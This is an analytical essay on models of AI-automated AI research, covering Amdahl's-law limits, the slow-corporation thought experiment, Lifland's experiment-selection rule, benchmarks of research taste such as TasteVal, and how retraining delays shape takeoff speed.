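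The post argues that real AI development involves much more than designing, running and analysing experiments. People also collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and check models for safety. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is far better than people at 150, somewhat better at 40 and no help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so development can go at most 100 times as fast.

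In the comments, supporters of the forecast replied that its definitions rule this case out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reads each milestone as a statement about the AI's weakest relevant skill. On this reading, an AI that can do the best researchers' whole job is at least as good as they are even at that skill, and it works 30 times as fast. If it did the 10 difficult activities no better than they do but 30 times as fast, the ceiling would rise from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. The post's author answered that speed doesn't help where quality is lacking, since a huge number of fast AIs that choose experiments badly might not be worth much.

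In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the author accepted Greenblatt's reading, under which an AI that reaches a milestone is by definition not held back by any human task. The author therefore withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But the milestones are also harder to reach under this reading, so the author now expected them to take longer.

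Once AI can do every task in AI research, the variety of tasks can't be what limits progress. One commenter on the original post argued this using the example of pure mathematics, assuming for the sake of argument that it needs no computing. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all working at 1,000 times normal speed, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. Any remaining limit on AI research has to come from something outside the researchers, such as the computing their experiments need or the time a training run takes.

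The main objection to that limit is that AI could change the experiments themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law, eliminating all the other work could at most double the speed. But the AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. In the running example, throughput can rise to at most 6 times the original rate, but if each experiment also taught the team twice as much, progress could rise to 12 times its original rate.

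How far this can go is very uncertain. The same commenter thought that much better research taste and flawless execution might make experiments more than 100 times as useful for a given amount of computing. The commenter argued that the best employee at an AI company is probably 10 times as good at using computing as the median one, so an AI that was ahead of the best employee by twice that gap (10 times, then 10 times again) would be 100 times as good as that employee. That extrapolates well beyond anything anyone has observed. The post's author agreed that choosing experiments well could make up for some slow steps but doubted that it could make up for all of them, and expected AI to learn this skill long after it learned to code.

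Running smaller experiments is another way around the limit, but it helps only if the results hold for large models. A commenter on a related post guessed that AI companies test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the computing used in the final run, since many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one. Another commenter asked whether experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could ever have led to today's reasoning models. But several older inventions, including the transformer architecture, have kept working through enormous increases in scale. An AI company could also choose to build a smaller final model and run many experiments close to its size. One estimate in that discussion was that using a thousandth of the computing would set the company back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research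 went fast enough.

Amdahl's law probably limits the speedup more in sciences whose slow steps are outside the researchers' control. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists such steps as legal agreements between universities, permission to use protected genetic data, hiring, visas and peer review, which can take months or years. Blekhman thinks AI currently improves almost none of them. An AI company controls more of its own process and can redesign an experiment that takes too long. The economic model in Jones (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for such differences between fields. Its three main inputs are the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law is the case with the strongest possible bottlenecks, because it assumes that every project needs a fixed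 amount of every step.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers the reverse question of how much progress a company would lose if its researchers were slower. It describes three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of running an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
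|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that hired rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers that think 50 times as fast, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp's researchers are slowed down by roughly the same factor. The main author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a year. If so, the similar jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least about 10-fold, and the author's best guess is 20-fold.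 Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make far less progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little more, has to explain why the speed of today's researchers happens to be the point where extra speed stops helping.

Holding total computing fixed makes the effects of the other inputs easier to see. Extra researchers help less than extra speed because they must divide the work and may repeat it. One commenter worried that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. The thought experiment allows for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only 5-fold while raising AutomatedCorp's 50-fold. Under the returns it assumes, each change is worth only about a factor of 3. Lifland's model has no such penalty, so doubling the number of teams doubles the number of experiments.

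Trammell argues that any set of tools limits how many researchers can work usefully at once. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements, each building on the last. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records, but he still expects a limit.

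The comparison is weakest on serial time. A literal AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on a single training run. Real AI researchers couldn't, because their 50 years would pass in one calendar year, and a two-week run would feel to them like nearly two years. Readers are therefore meant to ignore AutomatedCorp's extra calendar time. One commenter found it hard to do so, because using ten times as many chips doesn't generally make a training run ten times as fast. Another pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no time for a normal training run. It would do badly partly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, and a company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have developed methods that suited them better.

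The running example shows how the symmetry can fail. If the team worked 50 times as slowly, its serial time would be 200 weeks and its throughput would fall 50-fold. If it worked 50 times as fast, its throughput would rise less than 6-fold, because the runs would limit it. The main author anticipates this sort of objection with a story about aliens who do research 50 times as slowly as people. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude that they would gain little from becoming as fast as us, and they would be wrong. The author says that, without specific evidence about where we stand, we should expect about as much from the next jump as from the last.

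In the running example, the aliens would be right to expect a 50-fold gain from reaching human speed but badly wrong to expect another 50-fold gain after that. They couldn't foresee this from their own experience, because their runs would always finish long before they were ready for the next one. They could find the limit only by measuring how long runs take and how many they can do at once. The author doubts that studying how AI research works now can settle the question for that field, but thinks experiments that vary the amount of labour could.

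## How do these models represent the choice of experiments?

In *Pseudocode for the model*, the choice of experiments depends on a single number, the team's research taste *T*. The team draws *T* experiments at random and does the one with the highest efficiency multiplier per week of serial time, so even a team with a taste of 100 looks at only 1% of the pool.

### The best of several draws

Suppose for now that teams rank experiments by value alone and that values follow the lognormal formula *m* × e^(*σz*), with median *m*, spread *σ* and a bell-curve draw *z*. A larger *z* always means a more valuable experiment, so the best of *T* experiments is the one with the largest of *T* draws. On average, that largest draw is:

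*E*(*T*) = *T* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*T*−1) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. The integral runs over every *x* and counts the cases in which one draw lands there and the other *T* − 1 fall below it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that is easier to use: (0.2069 ln ln *T* + 0.942)⁴.

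The chosen experiment is typically worth *m* × e^(*σE*(*T*)). The table gives this value as a multiple of the median experiment's.

| Taste | Average largest draw | Value if *σ* = 0.5 | Value if *σ* = 1 | Value if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 | 12 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.1 | 26 | 650 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 6.9 | 47 | 2,200 |

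The returns to extra draws diminish quickly. With *σ* at 1, going from 1 draw to 10 makes the chosen experiment 4.7 times as valuable, but going from 100 to 1,000 only about doubles its value. After *T* draws, the next one has only a 1 in *T* + 1 chance of being the best so far, and if it is, it usually beats the previous best by a small margin because the tail of the bell curve falls off so fast. The last row gives the maximum, since Lifland's pool holds only 10,000 experiments.

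A common shortcut replaces *E*(*T*) with √(2 ln *T*). DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend against it unless *T* is enormous. For 10,000 draws, the shortcut gives 4.29 instead of 3.85. With *σ* at 1, the 0.44 difference would overstate the value of the best experiment by more than half.

The assumed spread matters even more than the number of draws. A team with a taste of 10 and a *σ* of 2 does nearly as well as one with a taste of 1,000 and a *σ* of 1. Lifland's note gives neither number, and a taste of 100 could mean experiments 3.5 or 150 times as valuable as the median, depending on *σ*. A modeller therefore can't estimate taste separately from the spread.

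### Gain per week

The actual rule also divides by serial time, and as documented, this can lead the team to choose a much worse experiment. Suppose one experiment takes a week of the team's time and makes the algorithms 2% more efficient, and another takes two weeks and makes them 10% more efficient. The first scores 1.02/1 = 1.02 and the second scores 1.10/2 = 0.55, so the team does the first.

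But gains compound, so ten weeks of experiments like the first would make the algorithms 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 times as efficient, and ten weeks of experiments like the second would make them 1.10⁵ = 1.61 times as efficient. Logarithms rank the experiments correctly because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The logarithmic gain per week is 0.020 for the first experiment and 0.048 for the second, more than twice as much.

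A multiplier of 1 means no gain, so a one-week experiment that achieved nothing would score 1.00 and still beat the 10% improvement. If most multipliers are within a few percent of 1, the team would in effect just choose the shortest experiment. Suppose serial times are lognormal with a *σ* of 0.8. A team with a taste of 10 would then choose experiments that take about 0.29 times the median serial time, with gains barely better than average, so higher taste would speed up research mainly by shortening experiments.

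These points apply to the rule in the note. The code may well subtract 1 from the multiplier or take its logarithm, either of which would fix the example.

Leaving out runtime causes a different problem. Suppose experiments X and Y offer the same gain. X takes 4 weeks of the team's time and a 2-week run, as in the running example, while Y takes 3 weeks and a 5-week run. The rule favours Y. Without AI this is the right choice, because the team's time is the bottleneck and the team can complete an experiment like Y every 3 weeks but one like X only every 4. Adding runtime to serial time, as Lifland tried, would favour X, which totals 6 weeks against Y's 8. That may be why he found it hurt.

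If AI speeds up tasks 5-fold and the team can have at most three experiments under way, the runs become the bottleneck. The team could complete 1.07 experiments like X per week but only 0.54 like Y, yet the rule still ranks Y higher. A better rule would give runtime more weight as AI made the team faster.

### Imperfect judgement

Teams in the model know exactly how much each experiment they draw will improve the algorithms. Real researchers have to guess. Suppose a team's estimate of each experiment's logarithmic value is off by a random error with standard deviation *τ*. The experiment with the highest estimate will then be partly good and partly lucky. Its typical value falls to *m* × e^(*ρσE*(*T*)), where:

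*ρ* = *σ* / √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

This *ρ* is the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true values. If *σ* and *τ* are both 1, *ρ* is 0.71, and a team with a taste of 100 gets an experiment worth 5.9 times the median instead of 12 times. The team's own estimate for that experiment would be about 35 times the median, so the experiment would nearly always fall short of the estimate unless the team discounted its estimates.

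If the errors are twice as large as the real differences, *ρ* falls to 0.45 and the same team gets only 3.1 times the median. It would have to consider about 2,000 experiments to do as well as a perfect judge who considered 10. An AI that proposes many experiments but can't tell which are good would therefore add much less than you would expect from the number it proposes.

### Using up the good experiments

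If completed experiments leave the pool, teams with good taste gradually use up the best ones, because the pool never refills. The next table shows how fast this happens with perfect judgement, a *σ* of 1 and a ranking by value alone. Each entry is the value of the team's median choice, relative to the median experiment in the original pool. At the running example's pace, the company's ten teams complete 130 experiments in a year and 650 in five years.

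| Taste | At the start | After 130 experiments | After 650 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 12 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9.3 | 4.5 |

In this model, research gets harder only because people choose well. Teams with a taste of 1 choose at random, which leaves the rest of the pool as good as before, so the value of their experiments never declines. At first, teams with a taste of 1,000 choose experiments twice as valuable as teams with a taste of 100 do. After a year the difference has almost disappeared, because both have done most of the best experiments, though the teams with more taste did them sooner. If AI made research 5 times as fast, the company would go through all 650 experiments in a year.

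Assuming a fixed pool is probably too pessimistic over long periods, because real results suggest new experiments that nobody could have listed beforehand. It may also overstate what weak researchers can achieve, because any team in the model can find the best experiment by chance and carry it out, whatever its research taste. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the rest. In this model, extra agents of the same kind soon add very little, and further progress requires an agent with a longer reach.

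### Prioritised search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) presents a related economic model in which better judgement has an explicit value. An innovator is looking for one design that works, such as a molecule that binds to a particular protein. A predictive model, which could be a scientist's intuition or an AI, gives each design a probability of success. The innovator tests the designs from most to least promising, and stops after the first success or when the next design's chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test.

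For example, suppose that a test costs 5% of what a success is worth, and that the five best designs have success probabilities of 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 3% (all invented numbers). The first four are worth testing. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 52%, and the search takes 2.8 tests on average. Suppose a better predictive model changes the probabilities to 45%, 15%, 4%, 3% and 1%. The probabilities still add up to the same total, but the best design stands out more. Only the first two are now worth testing, the chance of success is 53%, and the search takes about 1.6 tests on average.

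Better prediction thus reduces the number of tests here without finding many more successes. Agrawal and colleagues point out that it can also lead to more tests, because more designs look promising enough to try. The company in Lifland's model never has to decide when to stop experimenting, since its experiments require only time and it can always use another improvement.

In the economic model, if two designs have the same expected value, the innovator should first test the riskier one, which has a lower chance of success but a higher payoff, because a big success ends the search early. The innovator may also test a design that will probably fail if the result would improve later predictions. Lifland's teams have no reason to do either, because they know every payoff in advance and learn nothing about the other experiments from doing one.

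This also leaves out a drawback of running experiments in parallel. In the running example, the team starts preparing B in week 3, four weeks before it learns anything from A. With a 5-fold task speedup, it commits to three experiments before seeing any results. A real team would often choose B differently if it knew how A turned out. Agrawal and colleagues find that when tests are slow, it is better to test several designs at once, but when tests are fast, it is better to test them one at a time and stop at the first success. Shorter runs could therefore help real research beyond increasing throughput, because teams could use more of the earlier results to choose each experiment.

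### How much do researchers differ?

The main estimate of the value of taste in *AI 2027* comes from a very small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4. The median of eight answers was a factor of 6.25, with a factor of 3.25 coming from research taste alone. Their forecast uses the square root of 6.25, a 2.5-fold boost, for making every researcher as good as the best, because they assumed that a real mix of staff was already halfway between those two cases.

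These are eight opinions from people the forecasters knew, about a situation nobody has observed. Even if 3.25 is right, translating it into Lifland's *T* requires guessing the spread, *σ*. Suppose the median researcher has a taste of 10. With a *σ* of 1, someone 3.25 times as good would need a taste of about 190, and an AI better than this person by the same factor would need about 12,000, which is more than the number of experiments in the pool. With a *σ* of 2, the person would need a taste of 37 and the AI about 190.

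Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people do. They expect this much room for improvement because taste seems to vary enormously among people and the differences don't shrink near the top. They speculate that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have perhaps 10 times the taste of today's best researcher. The pool couldn't represent a 1,000-fold improvement with a *σ* of 1, because its best experiment is worth only about 47 times the median.

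Their own survey suggests a smaller gain if taste is lognormal. In a company of 500 researchers (an invented number), the best should be 3.04 standard deviations above the average, according to figures in DasGupta and colleagues. A 3.25-fold gap then implies a *σ* of about 0.39 for researchers' taste. The best of a billion people is only 1.23 standard deviations further out than the best of a million. So if there are a million candidates today, the best researcher from a thousand Earths would be about 1.6 times as good as today's best. This probably understates the gain, because AI companies hire from the top and the wider population varies more. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Still, a tenfold gain from a thousand Earths would require a *σ* of nearly 1.9, or a distribution with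 a longer tail than the lognormal.

### Testing the taste of AI systems

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure AI systems' taste, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how fast they gathered citations over 15 months. All the papers were on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. *TastyBench* gave AI models short descriptions of two papers' ideas at a time, without the results, and asked which was the better project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did poorly, even when told to predict citations.

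This is weak evidence about taste. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and computing budget, and the sample contained only published work, so it couldn't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. There was no human score for comparison, and much stronger models have come out since.

Experts often disagree about which idea is better. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion and the removal of doubtful cases, Anthropic estimated that people would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

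*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but did far worse at matching its concrete approaches. However, even an excellent proposal would count as a miss if no researcher pursued it, so the test partly measures how closely the models' choices resemble those of researchers.

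Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided these problems by running the experiments. They built eight AI research tasks, such as curating training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test designs one experiment at a time and interprets the result. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code and reports what happened without drawing conclusions. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same AI coder, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

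Taste here is defined by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert reaches a score after 20 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets their average against the best of about three experts per task. However, Opus 5.5 mostly reached the experts' level sooner and didn't go far beyond it. Its final results averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

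Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

A modeller can't use the 2.3 multiplier directly in Lifland's rule because the two are based on different measures of time. Jaffe and Sherburn count only the hours when the chip is busy, so a researcher can think for a long time between experiments without lowering its multiplier. Lifland's rule counts the team's time but not the experiment's runtime. The multiplier would fit better in a model where computing was scarce and teams ranked experiments by gain per hour of runtime.

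Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results, which is the closest thing available to a measurement of the errors in judgement discussed above. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between identical runs made it impossible to get below about 0.21. The best models had closed about half of that gap. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by around October 2030, which is much slower progress than the 3-month doubling.

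More thinking may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or the current run had ended. It began to predict results and to list reasons for stopping a run early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high and it cost 53% more, but the confidence interval for that ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement.

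The experts still had some advantages. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The models also depended on clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

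TasteVal also assigned a problem to every participant, human or AI. Mahajan and colleagues call choosing the problem *strategic* taste, as opposed to the *tactical* taste needed to design and interpret experiments. A company with excellent tactical taste could still spend a year on the wrong problem. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of those with a multiplier above 0.5 combined existing methods. The experts' solutions were similar: 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known method.

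## How do results feed back into faster research?

The task speedup has so far been a number chosen in advance, but in Lifland's model it depends on what the teams have already found. Each finished analysis raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute. Under the speedup schedule, more effective compute makes the teams work faster, so the next result tends to arrive sooner, although the runs do not get shorter.

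Each pass through the feedback loop speeds up research only slightly. Suppose each experiment has a logarithmic gain of 0.02, which makes the algorithms about 2% more efficient (the earlier example used 1%), and the task speedup is the square root of effective compute. One result then makes the teams' work 1% faster, which cuts almost seven hours from the 4 weeks of serial time in the running example. But all ten teams save those hours on every later experiment. Once each team has finished one experiment, effective compute is 1.22 times its starting level and serial time is down to 3.6 weeks.

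The loop treats an improvement as equally useful at every scale, which isn't always true. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs with 100,000 times as much compute 4 times as efficient. He argues that such algorithms weaken the case for an explosion driven by software alone. But he thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

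### Filling in the speedup schedule

The program interpolates speedups between the levels of effective compute in Lifland's hand-written schedule. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, it does this "in log-linear space for some" kinds of work and "log-log for others".

Take a schedule with three invented points: a speedup of 1 at an effective compute of 1, a speedup of 10 at 100, and a speedup of 100 at 10,000. Let *p* be how far the current effective compute *C* has moved from one point, *C*₁, to the next, *C*₂, on a logarithmic scale:

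*p* = (ln *C* − ln *C*₁) / (ln *C*₂ − ln *C*₁)

If the speedups at those two points are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the two methods give:

- log-linear: *a* = *a*₁ + *p*(*a*₂ − *a*₁)
- log-log: *a* = *a*₁ × (*a*₂/*a*₁)^*p*

At an effective compute of 10, *p* is 0.5. The log-linear method gives a speedup of 5.5 and the log-log method gives 3.2. In the running example, throughput would be 4.4 times the original rate with the log-linear method and 3.2 times with the log-log method. The choice of interpolation method alone therefore changes the speed of research by more than a third, even though both methods agree at every point on the schedule.

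Between neighboring points, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the speedup by a constant factor under log-log interpolation, but adds a constant amount under log-linear interpolation. The three invented points lie on a straight line in log-log space, so log-log interpolation makes the speedup between them the square root of effective compute. The calculations below use this square-root rule and extend it past the last point. A real schedule also needs a rule for values past its last point, and the note doesn't give one.

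### Why growth settles at a steady rate

Let *N* be the number of teams and *g* the logarithmic gain per experiment. The logarithm of algorithmic efficiency then grows each week by:

*N* × *g* × throughput per team

Without AI, each team in the running example completes 0.25 experiments a week, so ten teams add 10 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.05 a week. At this rate algorithmic efficiency doubles every 14 weeks. As AI shortens the team's own work towards zero, throughput approaches *K*/*r*, the running limit divided by the runtime, which is 1.5 experiments a week. The growth rate therefore approaches:

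*N* × *g* × *K*/*r* = 10 × 0.02 × 3/2 = 0.30 a week

Efficiency then doubles every 2.3 weeks. It can rise indefinitely, but its growth rate is capped, so progress accelerates at first and then settles into exponential growth at six times the initial rate.

The next table shows this process from the start. It assumes that the ten teams' results arrive in a steady stream and that physical computing stays constant, and it leaves out the seven weeks before the first result.

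| Week | Task speedup | Algorithmic efficiency | Growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
| 38 | 10 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 46 | 30 | 900 | 0.28 |
| 55 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.29 |

Nearly all the acceleration comes in the first 38 weeks. Between weeks 38 and 55 the AI becomes ten times as fast at research tasks, but progress speeds up by less than a fifth. If physical computing also grew by 2% a week, the AI would reach a task speedup of 4 in week 24 instead of week 30, but the limit on algorithmic progress would still be 0.30.

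Runtime makes all the difference here. If runs took no time, the growth rate would be 0.05*a* however large the speedup *a* became. The speedup is the square root of efficiency, so its own logarithm grows half as fast, at 0.025*a* a week. This gives:

d*a*/d*t* = 0.025*a*², so *a* = 1 / (1 − 0.025*t*)

With this formula, the speedup would become infinite in week 40, while in the table it is about 13. The two agree exactly up to week 30, because the team is still the bottleneck. Someone who saw only those first 30 weeks couldn't tell which calculation applied.

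The long-run growth rate doesn't depend on the speedup schedule, as long as the speedups keep rising for every part of the team's work. A steeper schedule only brings the company to that rate sooner. If analysis always took a full week, each team could complete at most one experiment a week, and the growth rate would stop at 0.20.

This is a problem for calibration because Lifland fitted the model to research without automation, and many different limits are consistent with the same past progress. Without AI, the example team completes one experiment every 4 weeks and progress is 0.05 a week, whether runs take 1 week or 4. But the limit is 0.60 with 1-week runs and 0.15 with 4-week runs.

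### What moves the limit

A shrinking pool of experiments lowers the limit on growth. At the limit, the ten teams complete 15 experiments a week, so they pass 650 in about 43 weeks. With a spread of 1, as calculated earlier, teams with a research taste of 100 would then choose experiments worth 4.5 times the original median instead of 12 times. If the gain per experiment fell in proportion, from 0.02 to 0.0075, the limit would fall from 0.30 to 0.11. Growth would speed up, peak and then slow down, even as the AI kept getting better at every task on the schedule.

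Shorter runs raise the limit, so the monitoring factor is the most important number in the model once AI is fast. If the factor falls to 0.5, the limit doubles to 0.60. Lifland's note doesn't specify how fast or how far the factor falls. If it fell in proportion to the task speedup, so that a 10-fold speedup also made runs 10 times shorter, the team would always be the bottleneck, the limit would disappear, and the infinite speedup in week 40 would return.

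Any minimum for the factor brings the limit back, but the limit's level depends entirely on that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, the limit would be 3 a week, at which algorithmic efficiency would grow 20-fold every week. Some minimum seems necessary, because even a perfect monitor can't stop a run before the evidence shows whether the idea works, and a successful run may have to continue to the end. The lowest possible factor probably depends on how many of today's runs fail early or waste time on bugs.

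Raising the running limit has the same effect as shortening runs, so allowing six experiments at once would also double the limit on growth to 0.60. If the running limit rose by 2% a week along with physical computing, the limit on growth would double every 35 weeks. Progress would then keep accelerating, but it couldn't become infinite at any particular date, because research results in the model don't bring in new processors sooner.

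Research taste is fixed in Lifland's model. If it rose with the AI's capability, each experiment would bring a larger gain, and the limit would rise in proportion. However, the pool of experiments restricts how much better taste can help. With a spread of 1, going from a taste of 10 to a perfect choice from all 10,000 experiments makes the chosen experiment about ten times as valuable, and this advantage lasts only until the teams have used up the best experiments.

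In models without a fixed pool, rising taste can matter much more. The model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits taste into two skills: finding small-scale results that still hold in large runs, and choosing measurements that reflect real value. The second is harder to train because feedback is slow and easy to game. In the baseline, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI by 3 standard deviations at the first skill and 0.5 at the second. The model then predicts that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything in February 2029. Raising the second rate, which is uncertain, to 3 moves that date 20 months earlier, to June 2027.

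### Waiting for a new model

Lifland's loop leaves out the training of new models, a step real companies can't skip. A better training algorithm helps researchers only after the company has trained a new model with it, because it doesn't improve the AI they are already using. Lifland's program starts with the effective compute of the company's latest model, and a report from Open Philanthropy on takeoff speeds similarly tracks the effective compute of the largest training run. Yet in Lifland's loop, better algorithms and new processors speed up every team immediately, before anyone has used them to train a model.

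Some improvements can take effect almost immediately. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists better prompts, better tool use, more efficient ways to run a finished model and perhaps fine-tuning (a short period of extra training). In his scratch notes, Lifland considers treating improvements to the base model, fine-tuning and the surrounding software separately. A modeller who did so could delay only the improvements that need a new base model.

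The modified program keeps two values of algorithmic efficiency, one for what the teams know and one for the AI they use. Each training run adds only two events to the calendar, its start and its end. At the start, the program copies the first value. At the end, that copy becomes the second value, and the program calculates new task speedups from it.

The table compares the earlier calculation with one in which the company trains one model after another, each for 12 weeks. Each new model contains only the algorithms known when its training began. Everything else stays the same, including the fixed amount of physical computing.

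| Week | Speedup without delay | Growth per week | Speedup with 12-week training | Growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 36 | 7.7 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 48 | 38 | 0.29 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 220 | 0.30 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| 72 | 1,300 | 0.30 | 11 | 0.25 |

The model that arrives in week 12 is no better than the old one, because its training began before the teams had found anything. The first improved model arrives in week 24, trained with the algorithms available in week 12. Reaching a task speedup of 4 takes 60 weeks, compared with 30 without the delay. With 4-week training runs, it would take 44 weeks.

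The delay doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which still depends only on the number of teams, the gain per experiment, the running limit and the runtime. It postpones the acceleration, leaving the company's algorithms permanently about 26 weeks behind where they would otherwise have been. This is partly because training takes no resources from experiments in Lifland's model. At a real company, both need processors, so frequent retraining would also slow experiments.

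A company would probably not stick to 12-week runs as progress accelerated. *The longest training run* examines the choice behind this: starting early leaves more time to train, while waiting gives access to better hardware. Better algorithms create the same trade-off. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate *ρ* a week and the company needs a model by week *D*. A run of *L* weeks starts in week *D* − *L*, so its effective compute is proportional to:

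*L* × e^(*ρ*(*D* − *L*))

This is largest when *L* = 1/*ρ*. At the running example's original rate of 0.05, the best length is 20 weeks. At 0.30 it is just over 3 weeks, because the algorithms a longer run started with would soon be badly outdated. The table fixes runs at 12 weeks, so it understates progress in the later weeks.

Forethought uses this kind of shortening to argue that retraining slows acceleration but doesn't stop it. Suppose that, ignoring retraining, algorithmic efficiency must double five times before research goes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time. It can do that by doubling efficiency once more, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the computing. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining,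 the company now needs two, so the fastest scenarios slow down the most.

The argument assumes that a company can finish training sooner by spreading it over enough processors, and that training times have been shrinking for a while before AI takes over the research. If automation arrives suddenly, the first runs are still long and retraining slows progress more. Forethought built a spreadsheet model of this case. With typical settings, capability grew without limit after about 5 months if retraining was unnecessary. This took about 16 months when training runs initially lasted 100 days, and about 10 months when they initially lasted 30 days. The version with retraining also spends half its computing on training, so some of the extra time comes from having less computing for research rather than from waiting for training to finish.

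The AI Futures Project left retraining time out of its main forecasting model until August 2026, when it began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. Work on a policy plan had drawn its attention to the issue. The change made takeoff somewhat slower in the model and, according to Lifland and colleagues, made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Forethought's argument implies. It also lets the project estimate the effects of a policy that reduced the computing power available for AI development.

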